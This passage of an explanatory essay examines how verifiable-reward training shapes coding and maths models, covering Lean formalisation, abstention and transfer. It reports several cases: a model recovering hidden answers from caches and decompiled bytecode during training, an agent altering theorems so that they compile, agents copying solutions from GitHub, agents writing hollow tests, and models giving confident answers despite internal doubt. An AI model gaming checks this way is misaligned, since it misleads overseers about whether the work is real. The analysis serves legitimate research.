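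A formal statement can easily differ in small ways from the intended one. Lean's functions return a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Division by zero, for example, returns zero. A formal theorem about the average of a list therefore covers the empty list, with an average of 0/0 = 0, unless its author excludes that case. *ProofVMM* (2026), a method for auditing Lean proofs, lists such silent defaults among the errors it found in practice. It also describes a contribution with 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel had accepted, although none was a step toward the target theorem, which remained unproved.

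When a person supplies the formal statement and the model supplies only the proof, the person is responsible for making the statement match the intended meaning, and the reward is an excellent measure of the model's part. When the model also has to translate the statement from ordinary mathematical language, it can get the meaning wrong. Checking that a Lean statement compiles won't reliably catch this, just as checking that a program compiles doesn't show that it does what was intended. The statement can compile while omitting an assumption or weakening the conclusion.

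*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between compiling and being faithful on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 had tools for drafting, searching Lean's library and reading Lean's error messages. It produced a Lean version that compiled for 87.2% of the textbook statements, but two AI judges accepted the version as faithful for only 57.7% of them. Three human reviewers then read all 67 versions that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong.

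Zhang and colleagues switched the agent's tools on and off and found that error messages accounted for most of the rise in the compile rate. Nearly half of this rise consisted of statements that compiled but that the judges did not accept. The agent repaired its Lean code until the errors stopped, and some of the repairs changed the theorem. The study did not train the agent, but RLVR with compilation as the reward would favour the same repairs.

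Newer models are much better at translating statements into Lean. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of the translations it had made of the same statements without tools. A review of 54 rejected translations from the two newer models found only four real errors, and most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an older result from the FormalMATH project, in which 60.7% of valid Lean statements failed a check of their meaning. Leading models have largely overcome this difficulty for textbook material, where the wording is fairly explicit and the conventions are standard.

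Research papers leave more unstated. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into formal statements by hand. They reviewed each translation in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 translations that had passed expert review. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption.

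The missing assumptions were nearly all trivial. For example, one theorem has an upper bound with the factor log ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero, and the bound fails because the quantity it limits is always positive. Specialists would take ℓ ≥ 2 for granted. Other unstated conventions matter more. Browning and colleagues found that some authors don't say which definition of the Fourier transform they are using, or what counts as a solution to a differential equation. When the team couldn't tell, they asked the authors.

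Even mathematics, the usual example of a field with complete specifications, involves tacit knowledge. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, sorts formal statements that don't match the original problem into three levels, which also fit software. At the translation level, the original is accurate and explicit, but the translator makes a mistake. At the underspecification level, the original is accurate but leaves out a detail, such as a convention that experts assume. At the source level, the original does not express what its author intended, as with the instruction to retry timed-out payments. Browning and colleagues report that, by October 2026, contributors had merged 511 corrections of such errors into the collection, which has 3,604 statements.

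A proof attempt can help find these errors, since a surprisingly easy proof or disproof suggests that the formal statement is wrong. *Formal Conjectures* periodically runs AI systems on its problems for this purpose. Repeated attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems led mathematicians to refine the original wording. But someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, found that translating statements from research papers needed more expert correction than generating complete proofs.

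### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. In the typical coding case, the model passes the check without achieving the purpose behind it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two workarounds that the company's own coding model found during training. In some training tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working codebase, and the model had to rebuild it until the original tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool, worked out the file format and recovered the deleted function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs). In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode (converted the compiled program back into readable code) to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor discovered both with AI monitoring tools and says the workarounds became more sophisticated as the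 model improved.

The rebuilt features may have worked, but by searching the caches the model defeated the purpose of the exercise, which was to practise rebuilding a feature without the answer. If a company had accidentally lost a feature and wanted it back, the same search would be resourceful. Whether the behaviour counts as hacking therefore depends on what the person setting the task intended, which the tests do not specify.

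A model can also pass a check by remembering information that the task leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for the Django web framework. This need not involve any attempt to cheat, but a researcher who saw only the score might have thought the model had inferred an unstated requirement.

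Agents can also look up the answer. In several of METR's 2025 runs, the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a newer coding benchmark that allows internet use but gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution.

A model needs no such ingenuity to write a module that passes its tests but charges customers twice. Monitoring for suspicious behaviour would not reveal the problem, because the fault is that the tests don't check for duplicate charges.

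### How far better checkers can reach

Developers could write better checkers. In the five-requirement example, suppose they add a test for one of the two unchecked requirements. The pass rate falls from 86% to 43%, although the work is no worse. If training then raises the rate at which the model meets that requirement to 95%, the pass rate recovers to 81% and true success rises from 21% to 41%.

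The most ambitious recent attempt is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and defined what they would require before merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are "blockers", and failing any one of them reduces the score to zero, so the benchmark has the same all-or-nothing structure as U.

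The benchmark uses different methods for different requirements. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and the project's own tools check formatting. To check whether an agent's tests detect the bug, the benchmark runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model reviews readability and design. It can also adapt the hidden tests to a solution that uses different function names, which addresses the `get_annotation` problem.

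Running an agent's tests on the unfixed code is an easy check that would expose many inadequate tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow software and found that, in 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, analysed 86,156 changes to test files by coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. Agents that write their own tests will not close the gap between what tests certify and what stakeholders mean unless something also checks those tests.

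One FrontierCode task requires a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a long warning and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical today, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error stream. The maintainer made this a blocker. Opus 4.8 scored highest when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

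How much such methods can add depends on where the missing requirement is. They work best for standard practice, since a developer can write a formatting check once and apply it to thousands of tasks. They can also cover facts buried in a project, but somebody has to discover those facts first. Once an engineer has read the payment logs and corrected the simulated provider, they can easily write a test that each payment is charged only once. The instruction must then stay vague, or the model won't get practice at finding the requirement.

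Benchmark designers often put every tested detail into the prompt to make the grading fair. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that such prompts let models skip interpreting what the user wants. In Cursor's internal benchmark, drawn from its engineers' real sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long. In the public benchmarks it examined, the medians range from 1,185 to 3,055 characters.

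Requirements that a stakeholder hasn't stated take a lot of work to include in tests. A ten-second limit on the customer's wait is easy to test, but only after the owner has mentioned it. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. RLVR uses far more tasks than that, so developers generate many of them automatically. A hidden test of the ten-second limit would also teach little if the agent had no way to ask about it, because the agent could earn the reward only by a lucky guess.

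Qualities that people can recognise but not define usually need a judge. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it added rewards for coding style and communication, and added others when it noticed the model picking up bad habits, such as leaving long trains of thought in code comments. Tu and colleagues warn that changes as small as the order of the options can shift a language-model judge's results by as much as the improvements that researchers report.

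No checker can test for a preference that has not formed yet, such as the shop owner's objection to the words "payment pending". A test written before the owner formed that objection could only have recorded someone else's guess about what the owner would want.

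## How right-or-wrong rewards affect guessing and asking

A model given an unclear request can guess what it means, ask, or abstain by declining to give a definite answer. If the reward is 1 for work that passes the checker and 0 for everything else, abstaining earns the same as being wrong, so guessing can raise the reward but can't lower it.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose the model's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing earns an average reward of p and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is at least as good however small p is. Training then reinforces guessing. In a group of eight attempts, suppose five guess correctly, two guess wrongly, and one points out that the request is ambiguous. The mean reward is 0.625, so that last reply gets an advantage of −0.625, the same as each wrong guess. If every guess in a group fails, the model doesn't change. Training therefore makes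 abstaining less likely when some guesses succeed, and never makes it more likely.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L and abstaining still earns 0, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive when

L < p/(1 − p), or equivalently p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing improves the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the required confidence to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces this rule to Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can decline to classify something, and credits Kalai and colleagues with stating it for language models in 2025.

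### What a question is worth

Asking differs from abstaining because it can lead to finished work. Suppose the checkout's owner tells an agent to retry "failed" payments, and the agent considers three readings. The owner may mean payments that timed out (probability 0.6), payments the bank declined (0.3), or everything still unpaid at the nightly reconciliation (0.1). Assume for now that the agent will do the work correctly once it has the right reading.

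The best guess earns 0.6 on average. If asking a question reduces the reward by c and the owner's reply makes the right answer clear, asking earns 1 − c. Asking earns more than guessing when c is below 0.4. For example, it earns 0.9 when c is 0.1, but only 0.5 when c is 0.5.

All of this assumes that someone can answer the model's questions. In an ordinary RLVR task, asking a question ends the attempt, and the reward is 0 because there is no working code to check. The model would then learn to guess, even if there were no separate penalty for asking and the owner would have welcomed the question.

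The break-even value of c, the reward deducted for asking, also depends on how uncertain the model is. If the leading reading had a probability of 0.95, a question would be worth at most 0.05. A model that often fails even with full instructions has less to gain from asking. If it completes the work correctly only half the time, guessing earns 0.3 and asking earns 0.5 − c, so the break-even value falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Penalties for wrong work raise the break-even value. With a penalty of 1 and a fully competent model, guessing earns only 0.2, so asking is better whenever c is below 0.8.

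The developer chooses c and L. A sensible c would reflect the owner's time and patience, and a sensible L would reflect the damage from a wrong guess. If the lowest possible reward is 0, a module that charges customers twice scores no worse than one that fails to run.

### Hidden tests and common preferences

The incentive to guess can teach a model common preferences when it trains on many tasks whose hidden tests check requirements that the prompt omits. On these tasks, the model gets more reward if it correctly predicts what people want.

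Suppose 60% of the owners in the training tasks mean the first reading, 30% the second and 10% the third, and nothing in the task shows which one an owner means. A model that starts by choosing each reading in proportion to its frequency passes 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. It would pass 60% of the time if it always chose the first reading, so training on this reward pushes the model toward doing that.

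| What the owner means | Share of owners | Success when choosing in proportion | Success when always choosing the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that timed out | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Payments the bank declined | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Everything unpaid at night | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| All owners | 100% | 46% | 60% |

The average result improves, and most owners benefit. The gain is largest for requirements nearly everyone shares, such as limiting retries and keeping card numbers out of the logs. For these, judging by its work, a model that predicts what people usually want seems to have learned what the stakeholder means.

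Training leaves the owner with the nightly reconciliation worse off. Before training, this owner could run the agent several times and had some chance of getting the right module. Afterwards, every run produces the same wrong module, which may be well written and pass the tests the agent wrote for it. The owner can fix this only by spelling out the requirement, but may not realise that it is unusual.

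"Usual" here means usual in the training tasks. Many coding tasks come from open-source projects, whose maintainers have strong shared conventions about tests and documentation. A hospital or a small shop may have other conventions, and tests drawn from open-source projects would not reward a model for learning them. But if a project contains evidence of what its owner wants, hidden tests can reward the model for using that evidence, because the probability of each interpretation then differs between projects.

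### What training did to abstention

Researchers have mostly measured these effects on mathematics problems with a fact removed, because any definite answer to such a problem is a guess. In an example from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that fact, a model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Starting at 18 with 35 numbers would fit just as well and give 21.

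Shi and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. All four models still refused unanswerable questions less often after training. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale. In one of its problems, a student, Olivia, answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29, and the model must work out how many she got right. In the original version, a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so she got seven right. The altered version leaves out both point values. The table gives possible replies of each kind, with the reward Tong and colleagues later used in training and the score on their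 benchmark.

| Behaviour | Possible reply | Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | Seven | −1 | 0 |
| Stated assumption | Seven, assuming 5 points for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one | −0.3 | 25 |
| Abstention | The problem does not give enough information | 0.3 | 50 |
| Conditional answer | (29 + 10b)/(a + b), if a right answer earns a and a wrong one loses b | 0.6 | 75 |
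| Question | How many points does each answer gain or lose? | 1 | 100 |

Qwen3-8B averaged 22.81 on the benchmark's 274 problems before reinforcement learning and 8.66 after training on answerable problems alone. Its accuracy on a set of ordinary school problems rose from 84% to 94% during that training, so the model became better at mathematics but less likely to notice, or at least to mention, that a problem had no answer. The 14-billion-parameter version's benchmark average fell further, from 29.20 to 5.29.

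Llama-3.1-8B, the third model in the study, rose slightly under the same kind of training, from 3.28 to 6.18, while the two Qwen models fell. Llama had less room to fall. Tong and colleagues had also first trained both Qwen models, but not Llama, to imitate examples from their own synthetic data. The Qwen models may therefore have fallen partly because they lost a habit they had only just learned. That would still matter to a developer who teaches a model to ask questions and then trains it further on ordinary coding tasks.

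A broader survey, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), points in the same direction. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. However, both had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, so they are only indirect evidence about verifiable rewards.

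The better evidence in *AbstentionBench* comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the RLVR stage in both model sizes tested. But for questions missing necessary context, such as the dog's weight, the sharp drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples included few such questions. Verifiable rewards are therefore one of several causes of overconfident answers.

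Something similar may happen when an agent lacks a tool rather than a fact. Yin, Sha and colleagues report in *The Reasoning Trap* that strengthening a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning increased tool hallucination in tests where the model had either no tools or only irrelevant ones.

Apart from the larger Tülu model, every model that Shi, Tong, Kirichenko and their colleagues tested both before and after RLVR had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Tong and colleagues also tested some larger models without training them. The best of these, OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, scored 20.07, but would have scored 25 if it had stated an assumption every time. It's unclear from that score which part of GPT-5's training was responsible, and several generations of models have followed it.

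### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Several findings suggest that when a model answers an unanswerable question, it has often noticed the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that such models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to express this.

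Bottman and Oblomkov studied a model trained with a reward that made an unsupported claim the safer choice. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules, and after training it nearly always said yes. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to separate conclusions that followed from those that did not. Given a random conclusion of each kind, the same classifier still ranked the two correctly at least 92% of the time after training, so the model still represented the distinction even though it had stopped reporting it.

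Tong and colleagues have behavioural evidence for the same point. When they invited the answer-only Qwen3-8B to say "I don't know", it did so about as often as before reinforcement learning on one set of unanswerable problems (74% against 73%) and slightly more often on another (52% against 46%). Without the invitation, its behaviour scores on the same two sets had fallen by more than half. Shi and colleagues offered a similar invitation and saw refusals fall, so this does not hold for every model. Where it holds, training has changed the model's inclination but left its ability largely intact, which should make the damage easier to repair.

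Instructions can partly correct models' reluctance to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention with a system prompt that described when a model should not answer. Stating the penalty for an error worked much less well. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li told 11 leading models of the Gemini 2.5 Pro generation that wrong answers would lose up to 100 points and that abstaining was allowed. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong.

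At a penalty of 100, a guess is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues take the result to mean a prompt cannot override thousands of training steps that favoured answering. But a model whose confidence was mistakenly close to 100% for every answer would behave the same way, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Penalties for wrong answers

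Penalizing wrong answers in the training reward can teach a model to abstain on hard questions, provided the penalty isn't too large. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty, it answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

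The trade-off was milder for a 4-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer about a third of the problems.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for a right answer to a multiple-choice medical question, −1 for a wrong answer, and a reward they varied for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by guessing, so it should abstain when the reward for abstaining is higher. Their 2-billion-parameter model was right 46.8% of the time before training, so its break-even reward was −0.06. It abstained on 7% of questions at a reward of −0.25, 78% at 0, and all of them at 0.3. A larger model began at 67.5%,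 with a break-even reward of 0.35, and abstained on only 41% of questions at 0.3. The percentages are rough because there were only about 100 test questions, but both models behaved much as the formula predicts.

On open-ended mathematics, the smaller model did not learn to abstain when the reward for abstaining was −0.25. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the model answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before this training. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention to learn from. The size of the reward may also explain the result. The model was right about half the time, so guessing earned roughly 0 on average, more than it would have earned by abstaining. Abstaining would have earned a higher reward only on problems the model was likely to get wrong.

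Bottman and Oblomkov ran the most precise test of the threshold. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 70.1% of the school mathematics problems it answered, so the threshold penalty is 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering breaks even | Runs | Problems declined after training |
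|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

The model kept answering at a penalty of 2.93, which is above the threshold where it should have stopped, because its accuracy improved during training. Whenever abstaining earns more reward on average than answering, each update makes attempts rarer. But the checker also rewards correct answers, so the remaining attempts become more accurate. If accuracy passes the break-even point before attempts disappear, the model starts answering more often again. The break-even accuracy at 2.93 was 75%, which the model passed within 40 steps. At 9.38 it rose to 90%, and the two runs reached only 77% and 80% and ended up declining almost everything.

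Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, and near the threshold its outcome depends partly on chance. They examined it more closely in the task about facts and rules, where an honest answer needed a proof that a checker could accept and an unproved claim brought a smaller but certain reward. In two runs that differed only in the order of their training data, the average reward for honesty started 7% below the reward for the claim. The runs looked alike for 30 steps, but after 100 steps one gave the honest verdict in 76% of the relevant cases and the other in 35%. In a control condition, honest verdicts received random rewards with the same average as at the start, so better proofs did not increase the reward. All nine control runs that began below the threshold collapsed.

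The race may also explain why the model's abstentions rose and then fell in the logic-puzzle experiment. With a penalty of 10, the model began to abstain on almost all the easy puzzles around step 80, but by step 300 it was back to abstaining on about 10% of them. A developer who stopped training at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was far too high.

For a stakeholder, the pattern within each run matters as much as the average. Under the rule, a model should abstain on each problem that it has too low a chance of solving. The run at 2.93 did this to some extent, declining 11% of the problems that the original model had often failed and 1% of the rest. The runs at 9.38 declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Training seems to change a model's general willingness to answer more readily than it teaches the model to judge each problem.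 A reward for asking questions could similarly produce an agent that asks about everything or about nothing.

Increasing the reward for caution doesn't reliably help either. In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a model judged whether a program was correct or had a bug, and if it reported a bug, it had to give an example of the failure. When the reward for reporting a real bug was three times the threshold, two models recognised only about half of the correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%.

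### Rewards for naming what is missing

Adding unanswerable problems to the training set lets a model earn the reward by abstaining. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems rose from 8% to 85%, while its accuracy on one set of ordinary problems fell from 90% to 85%. The change had little effect on their smallest model until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

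Shi and colleagues also found that refusals rose on factual questions with no known answer, from 1% to 94% in one model. They took this as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That conclusion is premature because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to refuse anything that did not look like mathematics would have scored 100%.

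An "I don't know" is also of limited use to someone who could supply the missing fact. Tong and colleagues therefore trained with the graded rewards in their table, which gave the most for asking a question. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 51.73, compared with 8.66 for answer-only training, and the model kept nearly all the gains on ordinary mathematics. About 30% of the training problems had a missing premise. In smaller trial runs, a 50% share improved behaviour but cut accuracy on ordinary school problems to 82%.

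The new score is less impressive than the comparison suggests, since a model that abstained on every problem would score 50. A model trained with a simpler reward for saying "I don't know" had already scored 48.72. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer making up facts, and much less came from saying something more useful. The model began abstaining early in training and only gradually asked more questions and gave more conditional answers.

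Some stakeholders would also dispute the ranking of behaviours. Stating an assumption earns a negative reward, but the owner of a small project may prefer a finished draft that lists its assumptions to a question that delays the work. Some of the benchmark's problems also penalise a sensible reading. One defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n "for any positive integer n less than 10", then asks for 11. A model that applies the definition anyway gets 28, which is very likely the answer a person would have wanted.

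Identifying what a question is missing is a separate skill from declining to answer it. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly identified the missing information. For example, one problem involves finding x² + y without a definition of y, and a reply that wrongly identifies x as the problem earns only the 0.3. The trained model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions and correctly identified the missing information in 55.1%.

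Three variants of the training show where these skills came from. When reinforcement learning included no unanswerable questions, the model refused only 4.4% of the time. Without the earlier stage of imitating good examples, it still refused 65.1% of the time but said what was missing in only 8.5% of cases. Reinforcement learning alone could make refusal common, but the explanations depended heavily on examples. With the examples but no reinforcement learning, the model said what was missing in 37.0% of cases, so reinforcement learning added a good deal once the model had learned the skill.

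This model also had a high rate of false alarms. With a penalty of 1 for declining an answerable question, it responded "I don't know" to 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 0.5% for the version trained without unanswerable questions. With no such penalty, the rate was 36.2%. On a coding team, a 20% rate would be like an agent wrongly reporting a missing requirement in one of every five clear requests.

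Both studies also reward the model for noticing that information is missing without testing whether it can get and use that information. Tong and colleagues score a question as a final reply, so nobody answers it. The model earns the full reward for asking what Olivia's scoring rule is, without having to understand the answer or finish the calculation. Liang and colleagues likewise only compare the model's explanation with a reference, and they exclude requests whose meaning is unclear, which are among the most common reasons to question a stakeholder.

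The text of these problems is visibly missing a number or a definition. The instruction to add a retry module, however, reads as a complete request, so a model would have no reason to ask unless it first doubted the owner's belief about timeouts.

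## Whether training on maths and code carries over to understanding people

Most RLVR tasks state everything the model needs to know, so they give it little direct practice with requests like the one for the retry module, which rests on a mistake its author has not noticed. The training might still help indirectly through transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Transfer can happen because a language model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update that makes it more likely to double-check a sum may also make it more likely to double-check a claim about payments.

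### What could carry over

A careful programmer given the retry instruction would check the logs before writing any code. They would consider two explanations for a timeout (the payment failed, or it went through and the response was lost) and look for a record that could show which was right. They would also work out how a second attempt would affect the customer in each case. Debugging requires the same habits, and hard maths problems require all of them except checking logs. Attempts that show these habits reach the right answer more often, so training with a checker tends to reinforce them.

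Ordinary RLVR does not exercise the rest of the job, because a model can earn every reward without estimating who wants the work or why. The owner may want retries because sales are being lost or because customers complain, and may mind a double charge far more than a lost sale. Nobody's purpose affects the answer to a maths problem. Somebody's priorities did shape the tests in a fully specified coding task, but that person has already turned them into instructions.

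The training could even teach models to trust a problem statement when they shouldn't. If every training problem contains exactly the facts needed to solve it, models never lose reward by trusting the statement. The drop in abstention after answer-only training suggests that some models learn this habit. RLVR should therefore help most when evidence can show what the stakeholder needs, and least when the answer depends on the stakeholder's priorities.

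### Maths training and general ability

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on the same maths problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct final answer. They trained another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, after filtering out the incorrect ones.

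| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning on maths | Imitation on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

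Reinforcement learning on maths clearly helped with programming and planning. The evidence that it helped with less formal tasks is weaker than Huan and colleagues' summary suggests. They divide the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain on maths, and get 29% for the group that includes conversation, common sense and following instructions. Most of that comes from CoQA, where the score nearly tripled from a very low base. Without CoQA, the figure is less than 5%. A model that has only been pretrained may score 10 on CoQA largely because it does not answer in the expected form, which almost any reinforcement learning could correct.

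IFEval is the closest of these tests to taking instructions from a person, although its instructions are explicit, such as a ban on commas. Reinforcement learning barely changed the score, while imitation lowered it badly. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. After reinforcement learning, the model's choice of words stayed closer to the original's, and the words that shifted most were logical connectives such as "but" and "so". The paper's measurements of the model's internal activity fit this explanation less well. On the less formal tests, the average shift in that activity was almost the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) and imitation (38.2), even though the scores were far apart.

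### Maths training and chat

*Language Models That Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested maths-trained models on WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real users. A judge scores each reply against one from GPT-4, from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). The maths-trained models scored lower than ordinary instruction-tuned models.

Some of those models learned by imitating DeepSeek's R1, so they are poor evidence about verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo is better evidence, because other researchers made it by training a pretrained model on maths with reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested that pretrained model and trained their own versions of it on 7,500 everyday chat requests, using a reward model to score the replies.

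| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Preference reward on chat, no reasoning first | 13.4 | 48.4 | 50.7 |
| Preference reward on chat, reasoning first | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |

On WildBench, the maths-trained version scores 17 points below the instruction-tuned one but about 70 points above the model it started from. It nearly matches the instruction-tuned version on AlpacaEval 2 and does slightly better in creative writing. So maths training made this model much better at chat than pretraining alone had, though less so than training on chat would have. It is unclear how much of the 70-point gain reflects a better grasp of what users want, because a pretrained model often fails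 to behave like an assistant at all. The maths-trained version also came from a different group than the instruction-tuned one, with different data and a different amount of training.

The two preference-trained versions allow a better-controlled comparison, since they differ mainly in whether the model reasons at length before it replies. Reasoning added almost nine points on WildBench, so it is useful in conversation when the model is trained with a reward for conversational quality.

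A preference reward also misses some errors. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same kind of training, its WildBench score rose from −7.0 to 50.4, but its IFEval score fell from 75.6 to 57.1. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably judge whether a reply followed an instruction such as not using commas, though a checker would detect every comma.

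These comparisons change the training prompts and the reward together. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a study that varied them separately, using one training recipe and models of three to eight billion parameters. For maths and code, neither made much difference, and training on chat prompts with a reward model nearly matched RLVR on maths. The reward mattered a great deal for open-ended tasks, where gains required a reward model and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended. With a checker, performance on these tasks levelled off whatever the prompts were.

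If training on chat can improve a model's maths almost as much as training on maths does, the model probably had much of that ability already, and either kind of training brought it out. Improving its open-ended conversation evidently required a reward that measured that skill. But the study covered only single replies without extended reasoning, so it offers no direct evidence about an agent that can read logs and run code.

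All these chat scores also measure whether a judge likes a reply. Real users leave plenty unsaid in their requests, but nobody asked them whether the replies met their needs.

### Training on software

Software training is closer to the work stakeholders commission. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained by reinforcement learning only on resolving issues in software projects. It did better than the original on five other kinds of task, including maths and general knowledge. It scored 79.9 on HumanEval+, a test of writing single functions, compared with 76.2 for the original and 73.2 for a version trained by imitation.

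None of the five tasks requires the model to work out what somebody wants. But the reward measured how closely the model's change resembled the one the project's developers had made. Developers follow conventions that an issue never mentions, so rewarding resemblance gives the model some credit for following them. It also penalises good solutions that look different.

A much larger experiment followed in October 2026, described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly released model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks. The reward for each attempt was the share of the requested checks it passed, so passing three of 12 earned 0.25. An attempt that broke any existing behaviour covered by the tests earned zero, even if it passed every requested check.

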